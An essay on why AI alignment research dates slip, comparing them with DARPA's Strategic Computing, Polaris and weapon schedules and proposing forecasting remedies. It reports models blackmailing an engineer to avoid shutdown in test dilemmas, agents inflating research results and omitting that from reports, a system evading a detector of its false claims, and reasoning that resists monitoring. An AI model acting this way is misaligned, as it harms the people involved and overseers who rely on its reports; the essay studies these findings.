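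Battle management was the most successful of the three military projects. The Navy tested early versions at its Pacific Fleet headquarters and told the developers what to change. By 1987 one expert system could do in 90 minutes a job that took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy routinely used it to monitor which ships were ready for action. But this was only the first of five planned systems. Work on the second began nearly a year late, and work on the other three had not yet started.

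The pilot's associate started more slowly. DARPA did not choose its two teams of contractors until February 1986, and in late 1987 they were still preparing for their first decisive demonstration.

Vision and expert systems fell furthest short of the original hopes. Researchers were less optimistic about general-purpose vision in the early 1990s than they had been ten years earlier. Companies found plenty of uses for expert systems, but each worked only in the narrow area its developers had written rules for. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a leading figure in the field, wrote in 1993 that the existing technology had "no hope" of producing general, human-like intelligence.

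### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Strategic Computing never received its planned budget. It got $68 million in 1985 instead of $95 million, partly because some of its work moved to another programme, and about $104 million in 1986 instead of $150 million. Some insiders blame these cuts for its failure to achieve more. The cuts delayed the new parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and some military projects never received the machines their teams had been expecting.

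Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the problem was a lack of ideas. He compared pursuing artificial intelligence to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers does not help. In two years he cut the office's budget for artificial intelligence and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million, and he favoured parallel computers, where progress was faster.

Schwartz's explanation fits the evidence better, at least for vision and expert systems. When much faster computers arrived, the existing methods still failed on problems nearly as complex as those people handle. But Schwartz was too pessimistic if he meant that nothing useful could come of the work, because the Navy was already using some of it.

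In 1989 DARPA drafted a second phase, to run from 1990 to 1995. Machine intelligence, which had its own level in the original plan, became part of a general category called software. The programme then became one for high-performance computing. Like the people behind the alignment plans, DARPA changed the goal instead of announcing a later date for the old one.

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years. The programme helped to create several commercial parallel computers and, by late 1988, had supported about 100 doctorates in computer science. This may have been a good return on the money, but the programme did not deliver the autonomous scout vehicle expected by the early 1990s.

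### When did the promised abilities arrive?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the promised ability. If it was to drive on a road at 80 km/h, a Carnegie Mellon system called ALVINN did so in 1991, one year after the planned date. That took eight years from 1983 instead of the planned seven, a growth factor of 1.14. A German university's system had reached 100 km/h on the autobahn by 1989, but it could not detect obstacles, and shadows and puddles could confuse it.

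ALVINN steered with a neural network that learned by watching a person drive. Neural networks had been out of favour for nearly 20 years until researchers found a practical way to train ones with more layers. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. The 1983 schedule could hardly have allowed for a method that the planners did not expect to work.

Long-distance driving across rough country took much longer. In March 2004, DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over a 142-mile desert course. Fifteen set off and none finished (DARPA, 2014). Stanford University's car, Stanley, completed a similar race in October 2005 in just under seven hours (Research & Development World, 2025).

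The 1983 plan had scheduled reconnaissance in a changing environment for 1992, nine years away. If Stanley counts as the first vehicle with a comparable ability, it took 22 years:

22 / 9 = 2.4.

Even this is generous, because Stanley followed a route the organisers had laid out and did no reconnaissance. AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* describes a later DARPA programme that was still developing software to let driverless vehicles keep up with crewed ones off-road.

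### Polaris

Polaris was a nuclear missile that a submarine could fire while submerged. When the Pentagon approved it in December 1956, the Navy planned to have a missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles at sea in about 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Navy brought the date forward to 1960. The first Polaris submarine, the USS George Washington, left on patrol with 16 missiles on 15 November 1960.

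To meet the new date, the Navy accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles, which meant that the submarines had to patrol closer to their targets. It also avoided designing a new submarine from scratch. The shipyard cut in two an attack submarine that was already under construction and inserted a section for the missiles. The 1,500-mile version that the Navy had first wanted followed in 1962, still ahead of the original date.

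Many people credited a scheduling method that the Polaris office introduced in 1958, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). Planners list every task, note which must wait for others, and estimate an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration for each. They then find the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, because any delay in that chain delays the whole project.

In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded instead that PERT had contributed very little to building the missile, and compared its technical effectiveness to that of rain dancing. Its main value was political, because the charts and computers convinced outsiders that the programme was unusually well managed, so they interfered less. The timing supports Sapolsky, since the Navy had chosen its 1960 date and accepted the shorter range before it had PERT.

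PERT would also have been of limited use for planning machine intelligence research, because planners cannot list the tasks that lead to an unknown method. DARPA recognised this in 1983, when it said that its timelines left room for new opportunities and were not a closed PERT chart.

### Why did one succeed and the other fail?

Most of the science behind Polaris was already known. In 1956 nobody had a warhead light enough for the missile, and the Navy relied on the physicist Edward Teller's prediction that one would be ready in time. This was a gamble, but larger warheads and rockets already worked, so the engineers had to improve existing technology. In 1983, by contrast, nobody had a general method for machine vision that only needed to be made smaller or faster.

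The Navy could also cut its requirements and still have a useful weapon, since a missile that flies 1,200 miles instead of 1,500 can still deter an attack. Battle management had some of the same flexibility, because one expert system was useful without the other four. The land vehicle had much less, because a scout vehicle that can't handle shadows is of little use to an army.

Finally, the Navy could test whether Polaris worked. In July 1960 the George Washington successfully fired two missiles from under water. DARPA could measure the land vehicle's speed but had no equivalent test for machine intelligence, and the vehicle could pass its speed tests without bringing DARPA much closer to that goal.

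These two cases illustrate how development and discovery can differ, but we can't use them to estimate how often discovery programmes miss their dates. Both are well known partly because of how they turned out. They also differed in other ways that could explain the results. For example, Polaris had top national priority after Sputnik, while Strategic Computing got only about 70 percent of its planned budget in 1985 and 1986.

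Speech and vision make a fairer comparison, because both were unsolved problems in 1983, belonged to the same programme and faced the same budget squeeze. But speech researchers had methods that improved with faster computers, and they could measure progress by counting the words a system got right. Readers of DARPA's plan could reasonably have trusted its dates for speech more than its dates for vision.

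## Does the defence record apply to alignment research?

The defence record is a good guide to why alignment dates slip but a poor guide to how far. Alignment researchers are looking for methods that nobody has found yet, which should make their dates less reliable than the Pentagon's. But they don't have to build large physical equipment such as ships, and AI may soon do much of their work. However, AI has so far made the most progress on problems where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the answers to most alignment problems.

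### No known method and no agreed test

Most of the programmes behind the delay statistics started from an approved design, but nobody has a design for aligning AI much more capable than people. The least mature NASA programmes in the slippage data began at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 and took on average 78 percent longer than planned. A method for aligning superhuman AI would be at TRL 3 at best, so the data include no programmes that started from such an early stage. Strategic Computing's work on machine vision is probably a closer precedent than any ordinary weapons programme.

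Alignment also lacks an acceptance test. The Navy could fire a Polaris missile from a submarine and see whether it worked, whereas OpenAI's test for superalignment was to convince the machine learning and safety community. That community does not judge research very consistently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Experts might agree more often about a claimed solution to alignment, because they would examine it far more carefully than a conference paper, but they would still have no equivalent of the missile test.

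The models that researchers are trying to align also keep changing. Each new model can force them to redo finished work, just as changed requirements can force weapon engineers to redo theirs. This could happen to methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A team working to perfect this kind of monitoring could meet its deadline and find that the method had become less useful.

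### Does alignment training carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks its own models did this mainly because their alignment training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That training had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents that send emails and use other tools.

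*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix the problem. Co-author Jan Leike used to lead OpenAI's superalignment team. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training, then tested it on dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

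| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

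Training on examples of good behaviour in near-copies of the test barely helped. Examples with ethical reasoning helped a lot, but good scores after training on test-like situations could be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If Anthropic had promised to eliminate blackmail on this test by a certain date, it would have met that goal with Sonnet 4.5 without solving the wider problem.

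The last row of the table is more encouraging. In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, which is quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none was specifically about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of material also survived later training. Alignment training can therefore carry over to situations it did not cover, at least in these models.

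It is less clear whether the methods will carry over to much stronger models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence about how they scale. Kutasov and colleagues write that "aligning super intelligent AI models is still an unsolved problem".

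In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how each should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A developer that changes the earlier stages of training may therefore have to retest its alignment method from scratch.

Current models may still be well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger called most of them "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Both views can be right if today's methods depend on people being able to check what a model does. That would also make it hard to put dates on progress, because a team could do very well on every model it can test and still not know how far it is from the goal.

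### Quick experiments and plenty of money

Alignment researchers have some advantages over weapon builders. A destroyer needs a hull, a shipyard and several thousand radar modules, and a mistake in any of them can take years to fix. Kutasov and colleagues could change a set of training conversations and train another model. They say that trying many versions of their data was one of the most important parts of the work.

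Quick experiments make each attempt shorter, but the number of attempts needed is still unknown. If a team runs one experiment a week and needs 20 to find a method that works, it will finish in about five months. If it needs 500, it will take almost ten years. A shipyard works more slowly, but it has built ships before and can base its estimates on them. Software projects can also run very late, as OCX, the GPS control system, did.

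Money is less of a constraint for AI developers than it was for DARPA. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. DARPA spent about a tenth of that on Strategic Computing over ten years, ignoring inflation. But most of Anthropic's spending isn't for alignment, and OpenAI's superalignment team was short of computing power even though OpenAI was one of the best-funded AI companies in the world.

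### Can AI do the research?

AI could make a much bigger difference than either. No weapon programme has had engineers who became several times more capable halfway through the schedule. If AI systems could do years of alignment research in a few weeks, an alignment team might finish early even if its original plan was far too optimistic.

AI systems can already do a lot of the research. OpenAI says its AI research intern handles well-defined tasks, and the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and two experiments from 2026 suggest why.

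The first comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a new way to train a language model and compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper about this method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

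Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it on a generous assessment, but made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's report did not mention the repeats. Someone would therefore have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

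Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the human method. So models struggle to make a known idea work as well as to come up with new ones.

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that are harder to score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an AI agent and asked the papers' authors to grade the result. One question, about how to control the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, and GPU time on top of that.

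The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had started with, but dropped them after small tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although AI reviewers kept telling them that their papers were not good enough. The agents usually responded by adding caveats rather than starting again.

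GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions, except that it used up its budget in just over two days. Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

These experiments cover only three research questions, and each has weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its poor result in Epoch's test may understate what Anthropic can do internally. The human graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team also discloses that some members were known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself without human help.

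All the models that started without the human answers now have stronger successors, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An alignment schedule that relies on fully automated researchers therefore still requires an advance that nobody has demonstrated, though it could come soon.

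### Why did mathematics go so much better?

In the same month, AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics and computer science. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a general version of the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP.

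The second problem is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some terms that the permanent adds. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n.

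According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

e^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c.

A fixed power such as n^10 equals e^(10 × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power. OpenAI's proof gives the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, a slightly weaker bound but enough to settle the question.

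One likely reason AI can prove VP ≠ VNP but fail to write an acceptable conference paper is that mathematicians can check a proof. An AI system can try thousands of arguments, and the proof checker Lean rejects every one that contains a gap. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, so a person must compare the two. This is easy for VP ≠ VNP because Valiant wrote down the conjecture decades ago. But nobody has written down a statement that would mean "this AI is aligned", and doing so may be a large part of the alignment problem.

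Research on self-improving AI fits this explanation. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 argues in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) that such systems worked first in mathematics and coding because both have clear scores. AI systems can exploit weaker scoring. One system that rewrites its own code got around the detector meant to catch its made-up claims.

But checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, because the agents failed at Epoch's task even though it had a numerical score. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, even though an improvement to a measured quantity is fairly easy to check. It covered only public discoveries, and its finding on mathematics is already out of date because it came out before the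 November proofs.

The reliability of the check and the compute it takes probably matter too. Lean gives the same result every time it checks a proof, and a failed proof wastes little compute. A training run takes many GPU-hours and its score varies slightly each time, which is how Fable 5 could make a useless method look better.

Some parts of alignment research are easy to score. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations, and measured them on public benchmarks. It improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. AI could help a team with a deadline finish this kind of useful research much faster.

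However, Anthropic also described measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to its failures, as "enormously challenging". The Sonnet 4.5 case shows how a good score can hide a wider problem. AI may therefore speed up the measurable part of alignment research but not the hardest part. This could change if AI became good at judging open-ended research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

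### When capability arrives early

Weapon programmes usually run late, but AI capabilities have often arrived sooner than people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

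Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for 2025 were mostly close, with a large miss only on a cybersecurity benchmark. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

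The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though only by a little. Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months, a growth factor of between 1 and 3, would have worked pretty well. The same leaders announce alignment dates. Comparing a company's alignment date with an outside forecast of AI capabilities may therefore mean comparing a date that is too early with one that is too late, which makes the time between them look longer than it is.

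Suppose that in January 2027 a laboratory promises a tested method for aligning superhuman AI by January 2030. Outside forecasters expect the first superhuman AI in January 2031, so there seems to be a year to spare. Now suppose that both dates are slightly wrong:

- The alignment work takes 20 percent longer than planned, 43.2 months instead of 36, and finishes in early August 2030.
- Superhuman AI takes 15 percent less time than forecast, 40.8 months instead of 48, and arrives in late May 2030.

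Either error alone would use up 7.2 months of the margin and leave almost five. Together they use up 14.4 months, so superhuman AI arrives more than two months before the method for aligning it. If superhuman AI arrives 15 percent early, a 13 percent delay in the alignment work is enough to remove the rest of the margin. The median weapon programme runs later than that, and few people at the Pentagon would consider such a delay a disaster.

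The two dates may be linked. If superhuman AI arrives early because AI is doing much of the research, the same AI could also help with alignment. In the example, if it shortened the delayed alignment work by 15 percent, the method would be ready after 36.7 months, about four months before it was needed. But AI might speed up capability research more, since much of that work can be measured with clear scores. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the development and testing of safety measures.

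A developer could also wait. The Air Force can keep an old aircraft flying when its replacement is late, and an AI company can keep using its current models until it knows how to align the next one. This would be the best protection against alignment research that runs late, but one company can't delay its competitors. Anthropic gave that as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Without some agreement between developers, the time available depends on the fastest one.

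### What carries over from weapons

AI companies and military services have similar incentives to announce early dates, although nobody has measured the effect of these incentives well, even for weapons. An early date can help an AI company attract researchers and reassure governments, much as it helps a military service win funding. AI developers also face less outside checking than the Pentagon, so they can more easily set an optimistic date.

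Starting with immature technology is an even bigger problem for alignment than for weapons. The Pentagon can delay development until its engineers have shown that the critical parts work, as it did with "fly before you buy", but an alignment team usually can't, because most of its job is finding out whether the critical part is possible. An early announcement is therefore understandable, but the team has little evidence on which to base the date.

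Alignment projects, like defence programmes, fall behind schedule without announcing it, although in alignment the warning sign is more often a changed goal than a missed test. In either case, a reader who waits for an official delay will learn about the problem very late.

The defence percentages don't carry over to alignment research. The median weapon overrun of 15 percent depends on a defined finish, which most alignment plans lack. Even though alignment methods are less mature than most weapons, 15 percent isn't a safe minimum, because a sudden improvement in automated research could make some alignment work finish early, which would be very unusual for a major weapon. The mean overrun of 31 percent and the cancellation rate of almost a fifth have the same limitation. Better figures would require a record of several dozen dated alignment goals with clear tests.

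## How much should a stated date be discounted, and what would make it more reliable?

For a clearly defined engineering job, a reader can add about 15 percent to the planned time to get an estimate that is about as likely to be too early as too late. There is still a one-in-ten chance that the job takes more than twice as long as planned. A multiplier is less useful for an alignment goal, because the main uncertainty is whether the work will succeed at all. If the work has an even chance of eventually succeeding, a four-year date has only about a one-in-five chance of being met, even when there have been no setbacks yet.

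### Start from similar projects

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's duration from how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s.

Suppose a laboratory says it will build a new monitoring tool in 12 months. A forecaster starts with comparable projects, say 20 earlier monitoring tools, rather than the laboratory's reasoning. They divide each finished tool's actual duration by its planned duration, and count the abandoned tools separately. If two tools were abandoned and half of the rest took at least 1.3 times as long as planned, the forecaster's initial estimate is about 16 months, with a one-in-ten chance that the tool is never finished. They then adjust for anything special about the new tool, such as a working prototype. A large adjustment needs a good reason,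 because the people who built the late tools probably also thought their projects were special.

Some evidence suggests that basing dates on past outcomes helps. In experiments by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students stopped being optimistic when they had to explain how their past experience applied to the new task. Dwyer recommends that the Pentagon base its schedules on past outcomes. She found no significant trend in schedule growth since the 1960s, which suggests that a forecaster who had learned the typical overrun from early programmes could have removed much of the bias from later dates. The forecaster would still have been wrong about many individual programmes, sometimes by years.

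A forecast's accuracy depends on which figure the forecaster takes from the class. If a programme plans to take four years and similar systems average eight, Dwyer's equation for schedule optimism predicts about 5.2 years. By that estimate, a forecaster who replaced the plan with the class average would be almost three years out, which is worse than believing the plan. One who multiplied the plan by the median growth factor would predict 4.6 years and be about seven months out. The equation fits individual programmes poorly, but it suggests that a reader should correct a plan rather than replace it.

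### Which projects count as similar?

The choice of reference class can determine how much to discount a stated date. The table applies several classes from the defence and AI records to the same four-year plan.

| Reference class | Growth factor | Four-year plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished short goals at Anthropic and OpenAI | Mostly about 1 | About 4 years |
| Major weapon programmes since the 1960s (median) | 1.15 | 4.6 years |
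| Ten weapon systems of the 1950s (mean) | 1.5 | 6 years |
| NASA spacecraft that began at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 (mean) | 1.78 | 7.1 years |
| Cross-country driving in DARPA's 1983 plan | 2.44 | 9.8 years |
| Four long alignment plans, including superalignment | None has finished | No date |

An AI company could use the first row to defend its date, and a critic could use the last row to attack it, with both quoting the figures accurately.

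A forecaster can limit this problem by choosing the class before looking at its results, and by matching projects on what causes delay instead of on subject. For an alignment plan, the most important questions are probably whether anyone already knows a method and whether a test exists that would show it works. An interpretability project with neither has more in common with machine vision in 1983 than with a security project in the same company. But the closest classes are also the smallest. A single vision programme is very little evidence of the range of possible outcomes, while the 200 weapon programmes give a good picture of the range for a different kind of work. Dwyer limits her conclusions to the Pentagon's largest programmes because different things may delay its smaller ones, and alignment research differs from the largest programmes much more than the smaller ones do.

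The most honest forecast is therefore a range that covers several classes. Anyone who needs a single number should say which class it came from.

### A worked illustration

Dwyer's median and mean are enough to turn a planned duration into rough odds. The calculation below illustrates the method by treating an alignment plan as if it were a major weapon programme, so it is not a forecast for alignment.

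The first step is to choose a curve for the growth factor. A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice because it never falls below zero and has a long tail of very late projects. A quantity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. The bell curve has a centre, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures its spread. Dwyer's median growth factor of 1.154 and mean of 1.313 determine both:

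μ = ln(1.154) = 0.1432

σ = √(2 × ln(1.313 / 1.154)) = 0.5081

The second formula works because the mean of a lognormal curve is e^(σ²/2) times its median. A larger ratio means a longer tail of late projects.

A project is on time if its growth factor is 1 or less, which means that the logarithm is 0 or less. Zero is 0.1432 / 0.5081 = 0.28 standard deviations below the centre, and 38.9 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. A four-year plan therefore has about a 39 percent chance of finishing on time. Its median duration is 4 × 1.154 = 4.6 years. Only a tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre, so the duration that one project in ten exceeds is:

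4 × e^(0.1432 + 1.2816 × 0.5081) = 8.9 years.

Now suppose that 41 months, or about 3.4 years, have passed without success, as they have since OpenAI announced its superalignment goal. The same method gives a 27.7 percent chance that a four-year project finishes within 41 months, so 72.3 percent would still be running. Another 11.2 percent (38.9 − 27.7) would finish in the remaining seven months. The chance that a project still running meets its date is:

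11.2 / 72.3 = 0.155, or a little over 15 percent.

So far the calculation has assumed that every project succeeds eventually. Suppose instead that success was an even bet at the start. Of 100 such projects, 50 never succeed. The other 50 follow the curve, so 13.8 of them finish within 41 months and 5.6 finish in the next seven. That leaves 86.2 unfinished at 41 months, and the chance that one of these meets its date is:

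5.6 / 86.2 = 0.065, or a little over 6 percent.

The table repeats this for other starting odds. The second row uses the 85 percent chance Jan Leike gave in 2023 that some version of OpenAI's plan would eventually work.

| Chance of ever succeeding, judged at the start | Chance of meeting a four-year date, at the start | The same chance after 41 months without success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 15.5% |
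| 85% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 19% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 2.4% |

The starting odds matter more than the curve, which is a good reason to ask a developer for its probability of success as well as its stated date.

### Where the illustration goes wrong

The curve predicts that many projects will finish well ahead of schedule, but in Williamson's data on weapon programmes, only 8 percent were early and almost a third were on time. At those rates, a programme that has not finished early would still have about a 35 percent chance of being on time, more than twice the chance the curve gives. Managers work towards a date, so a programme's failure to finish early is only weak evidence that it will be late.

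However, a weapon programme on track to meet its date should have equipment with testers or users by the time seven months remain. Superalignment has nothing comparable, since OpenAI closed the team and OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is after the deadline. This is much stronger evidence than the time elapsed, and it puts the chance of success by July 2027 well below 6 percent.

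The calculation probably underestimates how long research goals in general take to meet. Dwyer's sample leaves out cancelled programmes. If just under a fifth of all programmes never deliver, as McNicol, Burns and Wu found, the time by which half of all four-year plans have delivered rises from 4.6 years to 5.4. The curve also includes no time for finding a method or for convincing other researchers that it works.

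The curve could instead overstate long delays. It gives a 6 percent chance of taking more than 2.5 times as long as planned, but none of Williamson's 108 programmes overran by that much. AI that can do most alignment research could also make an old schedule far too cautious. A reader who expects such AI soon should raise the odds of meeting the date, but state that as a separate assumption.

### Signs that a date deserves more trust

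A multiplier treats every announcement alike. A reader can do better by checking what the developer has published along with the date.

The most valuable addition to a stated date is a definition of success that an outsider could test. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems is vague enough that people could argue for years about whether it had been met. A laboratory could instead promise to find at least 18 of 20 faults that an outside team has hidden in its newest model, with no more than two false alarms. This goal is narrower, and a method that passed the test could still miss faults that arose naturally, but everyone would know whether the laboratory had met it.

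An outside judge adds much more when there is already a definition of what counts as meeting the deadline. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment benchmarks do not settle the matter, because training may have taught the models to game those benchmarks. Deadlines have the same problem, since a judge asked in 2029 to assess a vague promise from 2026 can only offer another opinion. The developer should choose the judge and the test when it announces the date.

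Dated interim steps let readers revise their forecast early. If a plan has four one-year steps and the first takes 18 months, a reader can apply the same factor of 1.5 to the whole plan and expect it to take six years. One step is weak evidence, but it comes from the same team working on the same problem. The steps should test the hardest part of the work, though, which the early demonstrations of DARPA's land vehicle did not.

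Readers should also ask what resources the team received last quarter, not just what the company pledged when it announced the plan. For superalignment, this information would have been the earliest public warning. A developer could publish the share of its computing power that the project used, perhaps a few months later to protect its plans.

A public log of revisions is easy to keep and makes all this easier to check. Anthropic's log for its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good model because it gives the date and reason for each change. A developer with such a log will look less reliable than one that changes its goals quietly, so readers should give credit for the log itself.

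These five signs mainly help a reader find out sooner whether a target is realistic. None of them shows that it is, because a team with all five could still have chosen an impossible problem.

### What could developers borrow from the Pentagon?

Independent schedule estimates would probably be the easiest remedy to adopt. Before announcing a target, a developer could show the plan to forecasters who have no stake in it and publish their odds next to its own date. Dwyer cites Levine's conclusion that defence reforms are most effective when they counter the services' tendency to "sell" their programmes. Independent estimates do this directly, although the Pentagon has used them mostly for costs and barely for schedules.

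Forecasters would need to see confidential plans, which used to be a serious obstacle. But Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who will get deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. They could estimate research schedules as well as risks. Asking them would take little effort, and after a few years their record would show whether they forecast more accurately than the company's own planners.

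A maturity scale for alignment methods would take longer to build. The lowest step might require a method to find faults that researchers had planted in a small model. A higher step might require it to find faults that arose by accident in a full-sized model, and the highest might require it to work on a model trained to evade it. Researchers would have to keep the tests out of training and give each method's grade an expiry date, because a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. Engineers rarely have this problem, since a metal part that passed its tests in 2026 will normally still pass them in 2028.

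A scale like this could make a date easier to interpret. A company that promises to move a method up one step in a year is making a much smaller claim than one that promises four. But the scale could give a false impression of precision, since nobody knows whether the steps are equally hard or whether the highest is possible.

The third remedy is a rule that triggers a review when the work slips by a set amount. US law has a similar rule for the unit cost of major weapons but not for their schedules, and that rule's record on costs is unimpressive. A version for alignment might require the developer to publish an explanation and a new forecast within 30 days if any interim step is six months late.

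That rule would not have caught the failure of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because OpenAI closed the team about a year before its first step was due. To catch a case like this, the rule would also have to apply when a team loses its leader or gets, say, less than half of its promised computing power in a quarter.

Developers would also have to resist softening the rule. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had paid the F-35's contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees intended to improve on-time delivery. An aircraft could be delivered up to 60 days late and still earn the contractor some of the fee. Such a tolerance can be reasonable, since small delays are often nobody's fault, but people soon learn to plan for the latest date that still earns them a fee.

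### Gates that open on evidence

GAO complains in the same report that weapon programmes pass their early reviews on "paperwork and promises" instead of on how the product performs. The alternative is a gate that opens only when the evidence meets a standard, whatever the date. This may be the most useful of the four remedies for alignment, because if the research is three years late, the gate stays shut for three more years, and a reader doesn't have to rely on the developer's forecast.

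OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes gates of this kind. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI separates research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards both undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, so it first has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also brings in outside testers before it releases its most capable models.

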